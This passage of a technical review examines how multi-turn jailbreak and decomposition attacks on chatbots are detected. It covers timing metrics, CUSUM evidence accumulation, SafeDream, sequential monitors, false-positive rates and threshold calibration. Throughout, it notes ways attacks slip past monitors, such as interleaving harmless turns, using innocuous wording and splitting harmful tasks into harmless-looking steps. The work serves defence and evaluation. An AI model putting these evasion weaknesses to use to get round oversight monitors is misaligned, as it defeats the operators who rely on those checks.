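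The last column of the table is an alternative from Sadeque and colleagues, in *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media*. It multiplies F1 by a speed factor. Each correct alarm after $k$ posts gets a penalty,

$$\text{penalty}(k) = \frac{2}{1+e^{-p(k-1)}} - 1$$

and the speed factor is 1 minus the median penalty. An alarm on the first post has no penalty, so a perfect system scores 1. The constant $p$ sets how fast the penalty grows, and Sadeque and colleagues chose it so that the penalty is 0.5 at the median number of posts per person. The eRisk setting, 0.0078, reaches that level only at about post 142, so it would hardly distinguish between turn 2 and turn 8 of a chat. For conversations with a median of eight turns, the same rule gives a $p$ of about 0.157.

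With that setting and no false alarms, detector A scores 0.53 and B scores 0.59. If B caught its five extra attacks at turn 8 instead of turn 6, its score would fall to 0.47, below A's, even though it would still catch every attack that A catches, just as early, plus five more. As with the mean, this happens because the speed factor covers only the cases that the system caught. Parapar and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that a missed case has no delay because it produces no alarm. The original version counted every person at risk, including those the system missed.

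### Earlier work on grooming and hostile conversations

Research on online grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, also began mostly by studying finished chats. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) traces work on early detection back to 2015 but says it has received much less attention. The paper contributes labels for individual turns instead of whole chats.

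The openings of these chats give a detector little evidence. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) divided such chats into six stages and found that they always started with friendship. Forming a relationship took up the largest part of the conversation, although the researchers had expected sexual content to. The chats were with adults posing as children to catch offenders, and some ended abruptly with an arrest, so chats with real children may develop differently.

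Work on hostile conversations has looked more closely at when to issue a warning. In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) forecast whether an online discussion would turn into personal attacks, updating the forecast as the discussion developed. They described the main difficulty as an unknown horizon, meaning that a conversation can end or turn hostile at any moment. *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment* (2021) pointed out that such models were trained to predict whether the next comment would be an attack, but were then used to predict whether any later comment would be.

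*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 forecasting models on arguments from a Reddit forum, half of which ended with a comment that moderators removed for hostility. It reports each model's mean horizon, the average number of comments between a correct alarm and the attack. The oldest model, from 2019, had the longest horizon, at 4.7 comments, but it also flagged 55.5% of the conversations that stayed civil. Gemma2 9B had the shortest horizon, at 3.9 comments, but it flagged only 34.2% of the civil conversations and was the most accurate model, at 71.0%. The horizon covers only correct alarms, so it has the same flaw as mean turns to detection, but the flaw matters less here because the two models' recalls are fairly close (81.1% for the 2019 model and 76.1% for Gemma2 9B).

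Tran and colleagues also counted how often a model withdrew an alarm later in the conversation. By a rough calculation from their figures, Gemma2 had withdrawn about half of its false alarms and about a sixth of its correct ones by the end of the conversation. Those withdrawals are useful only if an alarm starts a second check instead of ending the conversation.

People seem to be better than models at waiting before they raise an alarm. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Laerdon Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) showed nine volunteers the same kind of argument one comment at a time and asked them after each comment whether to raise an alarm. In their second round of ten conversations each, the volunteers were about as accurate as Gemma2. They flagged 15.6% of civil conversations, while the model flagged 36.2%, but they caught only 55.6% of the hostile ones. The 15.6% is seven false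 alarms in 45 conversations, so the exact rate is uncertain.

On average, the volunteers raised the alarm when the model put the risk at 0.61, compared with 0.72 for the model's own alarms, so they weren't simply waiting for stronger signs of trouble. They differed in which moments they chose, as the model's estimate of the risk fell straight after 61% of its own alarms but only 24% of theirs. Kim and colleagues concluded that people can often tell when an argument is about to cool down, and they built a system that waits for another comment when simulated continuations suggest that it might.

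This probably applies only partly to attacks on chatbots. Two people in an argument usually aren't hiding a plan, whereas an attacker can change the subject for a few turns to look harmless. Waiting one more turn is also low-risk in an argument that may still cool down, but not when the chatbot's next reply contains the harmful content.

### Figures to report together

Recall by turn avoids the problem with averages. For each turn, it is the number of attacks flagged by then divided by the total number of attacks, including those the detector never catches. The table shows recall by turn for detectors A and B, assuming that the assistant gives harmful content at turn 8 in all ten attacks.

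| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by turn 2 | 40% | 40% |
| Recall by turn 4 | 40% | 40% |
| Recall by turn 6 | 40% | 90% |
| Mean lead, caught attacks only | 6.0 turns | 3.8 turns |
| Median lead, all attacks | No alarm | 2 turns |

The mean lead makes A look better, for the same reason as before. The median can include missed attacks because it needs only their rank, and they rank last. A misses more than half of the attacks, so its median attack has no alarm. Where compliance points vary, it also helps to report the share of all attacks caught in time to block the first harmful reply.

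Neither figure means much without the false positive rate per conversation, measured with the same threshold and schedule of checks, because a detector that flags every conversation at turn 1 has perfect recall by turn and the longest possible lead. Neither Albrethsen and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues report recall by turn, although anyone who has saved the turn of each alarm can calculate it quickly.

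## When accumulated suspicion should raise an alarm

The turn at which a detector raises an alarm depends on the classifier's scores and on the rule for converting them into alarms. Suppose we count only the user's messages as turns, and the classifier scores an attacker's five turns 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. If the alarm threshold for a single score is 0.8, the detector raises no alarm, although most people who saw the five scores in order would be worried by the end.

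### The highest score, the average and the running sum

The simplest rule raises an alarm as soon as any turn's score reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch this attacker at turn 5, but it would also stop every innocent user who sends a single message scoring 0.6 or higher.

Averaging the scores doesn't help. The average of the five is 0.30, and an average can never be higher than the highest score in it. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that this holds even when later turns get more weight. With the same threshold, an averaging rule therefore misses every attack that a rule based on the highest score misses. A separate threshold of 0.3 for the average would catch this attack, but ten earlier harmless messages scoring 0.05 each would lower the average to 0.13.

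A running sum lets several mildly suspicious turns count for more than a single such turn. But a plain sum of the scores also grows in innocent conversations, since 80 harmless messages that each score 0.05 add up to 4. The total therefore has to go down when a turn looks ordinary.

### How CUSUM works

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a running sum with this property. E. S. Page published it in 1954 as a method for industrial inspection. It converts each score $s_t$ into log-odds, subtracts a baseline $b$, and adds the result to the total, which can't fall below zero:

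$$G_t = \max\left(0,\ G_{t-1} + \ln\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} - b\right), \qquad G_0 = 0$$

The system raises an alarm when $G_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Log-odds are 0 for a score of 0.5, negative for lower scores and positive for higher ones. With a baseline of −2.0, the attacker's five messages give these sums:

| Turn | Score | Log-odds | Log-odds minus baseline | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −2.94 | −0.94 | 0 |
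| 2 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.85 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.41 | 5.36 |

With a threshold of 4, the alarm comes at turn 5, although no score reached 0.8. A baseline of −2.0 corresponds to a score of 0.12, so messages that score above 0.12 raise the sum and those below lower it. If the sum is at zero, a single message triggers the alarm only if it scores at least 0.88, but four messages in a row at 0.30 also trigger it.

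Resetting the sum at zero keeps earlier harmless messages from offsetting a later attack. If ten messages scoring 0.05 came before the attack and there were no reset, the sum would be −9.4 when the attack began and only reach −5.2 by the end. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to find the step at which a model's reasoning becomes confident, explains that the sum with the reset is the largest total one can get by choosing where to start counting. In the example, starting at turn 3 gives 5.36, compared with 4.22 from turn 1.

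The last reset also suggests where an attack began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies CUSUM to the tokens of a single prompt and uses the last reset before the alarm to estimate where the hostile part starts. In the table, the sum is zero for the last time at turn 2, so a reviewer should start reading at turn 3.

The reset doesn't protect against harmless messages inserted in the middle of an attack. Three messages scoring 0.05 each after turn 4 would lower the sum from 2.95 to 0.12, and the final message would then raise it only to 2.52. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* tests detectors against several evasions, including interleaved harmless turns.

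### What the optimality proof assumes

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM is close to the best possible rule when false alarms have to be rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly the best. To define "best", one fixes a false-alarm budget, such as an average of 1,000 innocent turns before a false alarm. Among all the rules that meet the budget, CUSUM has the shortest average delay in the worst case, which is when the attack starts while the sum is at zero. (This budget doesn't limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is the aim of methods like those in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026).)

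The proof requires each turn to add the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A message that is three times as common in attacks as in innocent conversations adds $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, and one that is three times as common in innocent conversations subtracts 1.1. Log-odds minus a baseline gives the same number if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities and the baseline is the log-odds of an attack in its training data. Real scores are rarely that accurate, so CUSUM is only approximately optimal in practice.

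CUSUM also requires the sum to fall, on average, in innocent conversations and rise once an attack starts. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses CUSUM to detect when a language model starts making things up. It sets the baseline halfway between the average log-odds of faithful and invented text, so that, on average, faithful text lowers the sum and invented text raises it.

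Even the best rule needs time. If $\gamma$ is the average number of innocent turns before a false alarm, and $D$ is the average evidence in each turn of an attack, Lorden's bound is

$$\text{average delay} \ge \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

The bound is approximate but becomes accurate when $\gamma$ is large. An operator who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 innocent turns, and whose classifier produces an average of 1 unit of evidence per attack turn, should expect a delay of about seven turns. If attacks usually succeed within five turns, changing the alarm rule can't make detection fast enough.

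The simple form of the theory also assumes that each turn brings new evidence. A classifier that rereads the whole conversation at every turn breaks this assumption, because one alarming message can raise every later score. Suppose a user quotes a violent passage from a novel, and the classifier scores that turn and the next three at 0.30 because the quotation is still in its input. The sum crosses 4, although only one message was suspicious. An operator can avoid this by scoring each turn separately, but those scores lack context. Alternatively, the operator can keep the full history and set the threshold using real innocent conversations, so that it allows for some double counting.

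### A student with the same scores

Suppose a student studying for a computer security exam asks what a firewall does, why companies keep logs, which kinds of software attackers target, how attackers get in and how they avoid notice. The classifier gives the student's messages the same five scores as the attacker's. The sum reaches 5.36 at turn 5 and triggers an alarm.

Raising the threshold to 6 would stop the false alarm on the student but would also miss the attacker. Changing the baseline, or applying any other rule that uses only the scores, would affect both equally. If there are 20 such students for every attacker, any threshold that catches the attacker also raises 20 false alarms.

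The student and the attacker, unlike the burglars and house-sitters in the locksmith example, may have written different things, such as the student mentioning a syllabus and the attacker naming a company. The scores don't preserve that difference, but a second classifier that reads the conversation could use it.

### SafeDream

Yan and colleagues' SafeDream uses CUSUM, but takes its risk scores from inside the assistant. As the assistant processes the conversation so far, SafeDream reads 3,584 numbers from one of the assistant's layers. It measures how strongly they point in five directions that earlier research linked to refusal, and extracts 64 other features that it learned in training. A small network converts these into a risk score between 0 and 1, and CUSUM adds up the scores.

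When the sum is fairly high but still below the threshold, SafeDream uses a small model to simulate how the assistant's internal state would change over three more user messages. It does this eight times with messages drawn at random from attacks in the training data, and eight times with messages from innocent conversations. If the attack messages push the sum much higher than the innocent ones do, SafeDream raises an alarm without waiting for the real conversation to continue. The simulation takes less than a tenth of a second.

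The simulation tests how easily the assistant would give in to an attack, not whether the user intends one. If the student and the attacker have left the assistant in the same internal state, the simulation will on average give the same result for both.

Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on three collections of multi-turn attacks. The table gives the lead in exchanges and the false positive rate per conversation. It includes TARS, which trains the assistant itself to refuse, for comparison.

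| Attack collection | SafeDream recall | SafeDream lead | SafeDream false positives | TARS lead | TARS false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 1.11 | 7.9% | 0.38 | 5.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 1.20 | 6.6% | 0.55 | 5.7% |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 1.06 | 8.0% | 0.31 | 4.2% |

SafeDream raised alarms about 0.7 exchanges earlier than TARS, but it also flagged more innocent conversations in all three tests. Some of its lead may therefore come from flagging conversations more readily in general. Comparing the two at equal false positive rates would settle this.

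Yan and colleagues also removed parts of SafeDream and repeated the XGuard-Train test.

| Version | Recall | Lead | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.7% | 1.11 | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 1.49 | 13.8% |
| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 0.53 | 10.2% |
| With simulated attacks only | 86.2% | 1.01 | 25.6% |
| Without the five refusal directions | 78.8% | 0.33 | 15.5% |

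Without CUSUM, SafeDream caught more attacks and caught them earlier, but it flagged nearly twice as many innocent conversations. Yan and colleagues conclude that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. But a stricter threshold on the individual scores would also have reduced false alarms, while catching fewer attacks and catching them later, and they don't report that comparison. It is therefore still uncertain how much adding up the scores helps.

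Removing SafeDream's simulated futures unexpectedly raised the false positive rate from 7.9% to 10.2%. Under its decision rule, a simulation can only add alarms, so removing it should leave the rate the same or lower. Something else must have changed. The risk scores may have become worse, because the simulated futures also help train the network that produces them. When SafeDream simulated only attacks, it flagged a quarter of innocent conversations, presumably because simulated attacks can raise the sum whoever the user is.

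The baseline may cause more false alarms in longer conversations. Yan and colleagues define it as the average log-odds in innocent conversations, so the sum's average change in those conversations is zero. The theory requires the sum to drift downward. Without that drift, chance variation carries it up to a given threshold much sooner. The test would hardly show this problem because XGuard-Train conversations average about five exchanges.

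For each attack in the three tests, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns, so SafeDream couldn't rely on topic or length. But Yan and colleagues replaced any harmless conversation in which one of their three judges, including GPT-4o, labelled a turn harmful. This removed the borderline cases most likely to cause false alarms. The remaining conversations may also share a writing style that distinguishes them from the attacks. The false positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0% could well be higher with real users, and they are already too high for an alarm that blocks a conversation.

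All the results come from one assistant, Qwen2.5-7B, and from the same collections that supplied the training data. SafeDream needs access to the assistant's internal layers, and its developers would have to find the refusal directions again for each new model. Yan and colleagues also expect that unfamiliar kinds of attack may require retraining.

### Monitors that reread the requests

A language model can also assess the accumulated evidence directly, without computing a sum. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Yueh-Han Chen, Joshi and colleagues built such monitors for decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful task into steps that look harmless. After each new message, the monitor reads everything so far and estimates the probability that the overall goal is harmful. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the system stops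 the task.

The DecomposedHarm dataset contains harmful tasks for AI agents, which can use tools such as email as well as write text. People checked that each task had been split into steps properly. Adding unrelated harmless requests between the steps made the harmful goal harder to recognise. An alarm counted as successful if it came at or before the step that made the harm possible, so even an alarm at the first message could count.

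*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reran the 2025 monitor's prompts with a stricter measure of timing. The test used 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm, and a language model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's actions and the tools' responses. An alarm counted as well timed only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment the agent carried out the goal.

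Gemma 4, using one of the 2025 prompts, caught 94.4% of harmful tasks while flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones. But even at the threshold that gave the best timing, its first alarm was well timed on only 13.6% of harmful tasks. The best of the 14 prompted monitors reached 49.5%. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early.

"Too early" is a harsh description of some of these alarms. The period in which an alarm counts as well-timed starts with the agent's own message, so an alarm on the user's request just before it is too early, even though that is when an operator would want to block the request. When Pramod and colleagues allowed alarms up to four messages earlier, the share of well-timed alarms rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they compared. They also read 21 early alarms and found that many were on preparatory steps. Only one was raised when the conversation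 so far contained nothing harmful.

These scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same harmless tasks they used to measure false positives. For Gemma, choosing thresholds on separate data lowered the share of well-timed alarms by about 12 points on average.

### An audit with 829 alarms

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) report much worse results from a sequential monitor, which caught 12.1% of successful attacks. They cite a "defense success rate" of 93% for the 2025 monitor. They ran four-turn attacks against six openly available models, with 1,000 conversations per model, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge which attacks succeeded.

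But this was a different monitor. Pratap and colleagues say the 2025 paper doesn't specify how to add up evidence across turns, so they chose CUSUM themselves. They also supplied the scores, using a keyword scorer for half the conversations and a language model for the other half. They report only the combined result. If the successful attacks were split evenly between the two scorers and the keyword scorer caught none, the language model would have caught about 24% of its half.

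| Outcome | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 306 | 2,220 | 2,526 |
| "Clean" conversation | 523 | 2,951 | 3,474 |
| Total | 829 | 5,171 | 6,000 |

The "clean" conversations that Pratap and colleagues use to calculate their false positive rate appear to be failed attacks. They divide 523 false alarms by 3,474 clean conversations to get a rate of 15.1%, and conclude that false alarms outnumber correct ones. But those 3,474 are all the conversations left after subtracting the 2,526 successful attacks from the total of 6,000. The paper describes no innocent conversations in this test, and it calls the whole set an evaluation under multi-turn decomposition attacks.

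If so, the 15.1% is the share of failed attacks that raised an alarm, and the audit doesn't show how often the monitor would stop an innocent user. An operator who wants to know about every attempt would count all 829 alarms as correct, giving a recall of 13.8% and no measured false positives.

Some of the 523 alarms may have prevented an attack. The monitor is meant to halt a conversation when it raises an alarm, and a conversation halted before an attack succeeds would count as "clean" and its alarm as a false positive. It's unclear from the paper whether alarms actually ended conversations. Gemma 4 had the highest alarm rate (26.8%) and a fairly low rate of successful attacks (21.0%), which would fit this explanation. But OLMo 3.1 had the lowest rate of successful attacks (5.0%) with alarms in only 0.6% of conversations, so the alarms can't explain all the differences between models.

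The monitor still missed 2,220 successful attacks, or 87.9%, however the other conversations are labelled. Pratap and colleagues argue that each attack message looked ordinary, so the sum had no upward drift. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the scores with those of innocent conversations. Or the sum may have risen too slowly to trigger the alarm before the conversation ended. With the baseline and threshold from the worked example, four messages scoring 0.20 would raise the sum to only 2.5, which is too low for an alarm.

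### The scores matter more than the sum

If every message in an attack scores 0.10, the sum in the worked example stays at zero, however long the attack continues. With a baseline of −3.0, each of those messages would add 0.80, but so would an innocent user's messages with the same score. CUSUM can strengthen a weak, recurring signal only if the scores already contain one.

Corll's own alarm rule depends heavily on the scores of individual messages. It searches each user message for suspicious phrases and scores the message by the kinds it finds. The conversation's score starts at the highest message score. The rule then adds up to 0.45 according to the share of messages with a match, 0.15 for each further kind of suspicious phrase, and bonuses for rising scores and repeated requests. A total of 0.7 raises an alarm. Four messages that each score 0.5 for the same kind of phrase give the conversation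 a score of 0.95, although their average is 0.5.

The rule caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 innocent conversations. Corll built nearly all the attacks from sentences in the same categories as the rule's search patterns, so the patterns were likely to match. On SafeMTData, where the attackers use innocuous language, the rule caught no attacks, while SafeDream caught 89.7% of attacks from that collection. Both methods accumulate evidence across turns, but phrase matching scores these messages zero, while the assistant's internal state apparently still contains some evidence of the attack.

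Corll's 90.8% may also be a little optimistic. The paper says the final test used conversations that were not used in tuning, but it gives the same numbers of attacks and innocent conversations for the tuning and test sets. Tuning had a large effect. Raising the maximum addition for repeated matches from 0.375 to 0.400 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a group of attacks with message scores of 0.3 then reached exactly 0.7.

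What a monitor is asked to judge can matter as much as the text it is given. Pramod and colleagues gave Gemma 4 the full conversation and had it judge either the intent behind the tasks as a whole or the agent's current action. On decomposition attacks, the two versions did almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.960 and 0.952. On instructions hidden in tool results, judging intent gave an AUC of 0.521, close to guessing, while judging the action gave 0.985.

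Differences between the attacks probably also contributed to the gap between the audit and the 2025 results. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the individual steps in DecomposedHarm were more suspicious than their own attack messages. Pramod and colleagues' results fit this, since a monitor that read only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.904 on those tasks. But that monitor judged the agent's actions, so its AUC doesn't measure how suspicious the user's requests were.

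Itkin measured separately how much better scores and adding up scores shorten the delay before an alarm, although for invented text rather than attacks. With an average of 100 faithful tokens before a false alarm, a simple classifier that scored each token separately raised the alarm 30.8 tokens after the invented text began. A better classifier, also scoring each token separately, took 17.9. Adding up the scores with CUSUM reduced the delay to 13.4, and a network with a memory of earlier tokens reduced it to 11.5. About two-thirds of the total improvement came from the better classifier and about a quarter from CUSUM.

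These averages leave out missed cases, which may make the network with memory and CUSUM look faster than it is. It caught 24% of cases, while the better classifier caught 40% on its own. When missed cases were counted at the longest possible delay, the average delay was between 56 and 66 tokens. Itkin estimated that Lorden's bound was 1.3 tokens and that most of the gap came from information the scores did not capture.

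An operator can check whether CUSUM is likely to help by comparing the average log-odds of real innocent turns and real attack turns. Suppose the averages are −2.5 and −1.5. With the baseline halfway between them, at −2.0, each attack turn adds 0.5 on average, so the sum takes about eight turns to reach a threshold of 4. If a better classifier raised the attack average to 0.5 and left the innocent average unchanged, the baseline would move to −1.0. Each attack turn would then add 1.5 on average, and the sum would reach 4 in about three turns.

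## False positives in long conversations and rare attacks

A longer conversation gives a classifier more evidence about an attacker, but also more chances to be wrong about an innocent user. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of innocent turns, and its errors are independent, so that an error on one turn makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one false alarm in an innocent conversation of $n$ turns is then

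$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

For 20 turns, that is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%.

| Turns | 1% of innocent turns flagged | 0.1% of innocent turns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |

To keep the false positive rate at 1% per 20-turn conversation, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless turn in 2,000.

### Errors that come together

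In practice, a classifier's errors within a conversation are rarely independent. If a nurse asks about lethal doses of a painkiller, a classifier that flags her first question will probably flag the next few too, because the subject hasn't changed. Repeated flags are even more likely if the classifier rereads the full history each time.

Suppose 100 innocent users each have a conversation of 20 turns, and the classifier wrongly flags 20 of the 2,000 turns. If those 20 turns are in 20 different conversations, the false positive rate per conversation is 20%. If they are all in one conversation, it is 1%. The formula that assumes independent errors gives 18%, near the top of that range, so it usually overstates the rate per conversation, but the rate per turn alone doesn't show by how much. When errors cluster, the classifier also stops the same people repeatedly, while most users never notice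 it.

### Rates per turn and per conversation

MindGuard, the mental-health classifier, raised 32 false alarms on 1,092 safe messages, a rate of 2.9%. Zscaler's classifier flagged 2.8% of innocent conversations. These rates aren't directly comparable because the first is per message and the second is per conversation. MindGuard's false alarms could have fallen in two or three of its 67 test conversations or in 32 different ones, so its rate per conversation could be anywhere from about 3% to 48%.

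The 0.05% of live traffic that Cunningham and colleagues reported is also a rate per query, so it could amount to up to 1% of conversations that are 20 queries long. *SpecGuard* avoids this confusion by running the rival guards on every turn and combining each guard's alarms into one verdict per conversation before comparing them.

The ordinary classifier that Qiu and Li tested flagged all 328 innocent conversations when it ran at every turn. The accumulation of false positives over many turns can explain only part of this result. The classifier had an 11% false positive rate on complete prompts, and if its errors were independent, it would take about 50 turns to flag all but one of the 328 conversations.

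### Rare attacks

That classifier flagged every conversation, so its accuracy was 63.4%, the share of test conversations that were attacks. On a service where one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, its accuracy would be 0.1%.

Much better classifiers also look worse when attacks are rare. In the test by Albrethsen and colleagues, DeepContext caught 83% of attacks and flagged about 3.5% of innocent conversations. If $\pi$ is the base rate (the share of all conversations that are attacks), $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate per conversation, then

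$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies DeepContext's recall and false positive rate to a million conversations.

| Base rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 41,500 | 33,250 | 56% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 34,650 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | about 35,000 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | about 35,000 | 0.2% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all conversations are innocent in every row. When one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the operator gets about 42 false alarms for each attack caught. For half the alarms to be correct at that base rate, DeepContext would have to flag only about 0.08% of innocent conversations while catching 83% of attacks. Its test was too small to show a rate that low. An operator would need to test about 3,600 innocent conversations without a false alarm to be 95% confident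 that the rate is that low.

The 3.5% is uncertain. With 28 false alarms in 800 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from 2.4% to 5%. The rate also depends on the mix of conversations. Albrethsen and colleagues noticed false positives in complex conversations where the assistant calls software functions, and they suspect that the detector sometimes misclassifies technical instructions as malicious code. A quarter of their innocent conversations were of this kind, so a service without such functions might have fewer false alarms. Their innocent conversations were also short, with a median of four turns, and longer ones might produce more false alarms.

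### How common attacks are

The base rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and good public estimates are hard to find. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) explain in *JailbreaksOverTime* that privacy restrictions prevent researchers from testing detectors directly on model providers' traffic. They built a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, but its proportions reflect how they built it, so it can't be used to estimate the base rate.

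Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, offer a rough substitute. They collected 2,224,629 public conversations and sorted them by automatic toxicity score. The user's text was toxic in 110,229 of them, about 5%. In 36,288 of those, or 1.6% of the total, the assistant's text was toxic too.

Creo and colleagues call all 110,229 toxic conversations jailbreak attempts, but toxicity is a poor measure of intent. Their count could include a user who swears at the chatbot over a broken spreadsheet, but it would miss the man on Mill Road, who is polite throughout. The collection includes 78,449 conversations from events at the hacking convention DEF CON, where people were trying to break the models. Even if all of those were toxic, at least 1.5% of the remaining conversations would be too, so the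 events can't account for all the toxicity.

If 5% of conversations were attacks, DeepContext's precision would be 56%. Assuming an attack rate of 5% rather than 0.1% therefore changes precision far more than most differences between classifiers do.

An operator can't easily estimate the base rate from the number of alarms either. With DeepContext's error rates, the classifier would flag 3.50% of conversations on a service with no attacks and 3.58% on a service with one attack in 1,000. Reading the flagged conversations works better, because on the second service 1,000 of them would contain about 23 attacks, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. If the operator roughly knows the classifier's recall on real attacks, they can then estimate the total, including the attacks it misses.

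### A threshold that failed on real conversations

The false positive rate can also vary widely depending on which innocent conversations are used to measure it. Sheta and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 183 innocent conversations about subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. They chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on these conversations and the 537 human-written attacks. With a window of three user turns, that threshold flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations and 90.9% of the 2,000 real ones from WildChat.

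The higher false positive rate on WildChat seems to be due mainly to content. The synthetic conversations were polished and stayed on topic. WildChat users write role-play, discuss upsetting or political subjects and paste in technical instructions, and the scores of these conversations overlap heavily with those of attacks. A threshold set just above the scores of polite questions about cooking would flag most of them.

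Conversation length probably contributed less to the rise in false positives. Most of the synthetic conversations had only two turns, but even the full-history version, which scores each conversation once, went from flagging 15.3% of innocent conversations to about 91%.

F1 was also a poor metric for choosing the threshold. With 537 attacks and only 183 innocent conversations, flagging every conversation gives an F1 of 0.85, so maximizing F1 does little to limit false positives.

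WildChat contains some jailbreak attempts, which Sheta and colleagues left in as a normal part of real traffic, while Piet and colleagues treat WildChat as a source of benign requests. The jailbreak attempts can't account for the threshold's high false positive rate. Even if 200 of the 2,000 conversations were attacks and the detector flagged all of them, it would still have flagged about 90% of the rest.

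The threshold also failed on a different model. When Sheta and colleagues applied the threshold they had chosen for Llama to scores from Qwen, it flagged 39% to 83% of the WildChat conversations, depending on the window.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports a similar result. A detector with a threshold chosen on one research dataset flagged all 120 conversations in a sample from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users shared publicly. A related detector, with its threshold set to catch 90% of attacks in the researchers' own benchmark, flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of about 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, depending on the version of the benchmark. Another version of the detector, trained to ignore the surface style of each type of conversation, flagged none. The researchers had already removed conversations containing known unsafe keywords, so these rates may be too low for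 ordinary traffic.

### Choosing the threshold on the service's own traffic

An operator can avoid much of this by choosing the threshold using conversations from its own service. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also handles repeated checks. It was developed for AI agents that make mistakes partway through a task, but it works the same way for chat. The operator runs the classifier at every turn of some innocent conversations, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold near the top of the recorded scores. Because each conversation contributes only its highest score, the threshold already accounts for conversation length and any correlation between errors.

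Suppose the operator has 1,000 innocent conversations and wants a false positive rate of 1%. If the threshold lets ten of them exceed it, the rate in use could be higher than 1%, because the sample may by chance contain too few difficult conversations. A rule used in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) allows nine, which keeps the rate at or below 1% on average across possible samples. To be 95% confident that the threshold set from this particular sample meets the target, the method from Sadhuka and colleagues allows only four. This stricter threshold makes the classifier miss more attacks. For a rate of 0.1%, the same confidence requires at least 2,995 innocent conversations, and with that minimum none of them may exceed the threshold.

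Recorded traffic also contains attacks that nobody has labelled. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, one attack among 1,000 conversations hardly affects the threshold. At 0.1%, only one conversation may exceed the threshold, and if that one is the attack, the threshold will be higher than it needs to be. The operator can prevent this by checking only the highest-scoring conversations for attacks, since the rest don't affect the threshold.

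A realistic threshold greatly lowers a weak classifier's recall. The three-turn detector that Sheta and colleagues tested caught 40% of the human-written attacks when its threshold was set to flag 10% of WildChat conversations, and a stricter threshold would catch even fewer.

Anthropic had better results with *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its researchers chose thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while adding at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on multi-turn WildChat queries, and they allowed up to 5% on single-turn queries. Refusals in real Claude conversations then rose by 0.38 percentage points. The limits chosen on WildChat therefore seem to have worked reasonably well on another service, although some of the added refusals may have been correct.

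Schirmer and colleagues tested calibrated thresholds on conversations in which people had tried to get harmful output from a language model. They ran Llama Guard on the conversation so far at every turn, and the false positive rate stayed within its target. But the "safe" conversations were failed attacks, so this rate doesn't measure how many innocent users the system would stop. Recall stayed below 80%, while a detector trained specifically for a different dataset reached nearly 100% on that dataset.

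A detector's calibration also goes out of date. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their data, and over the next nine months the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts reduced misses from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. All the attacks were single messages, and none were designed to get past this detector, so an attacker who targeted it could probably make it fail sooner.

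### Thresholds that depend on length

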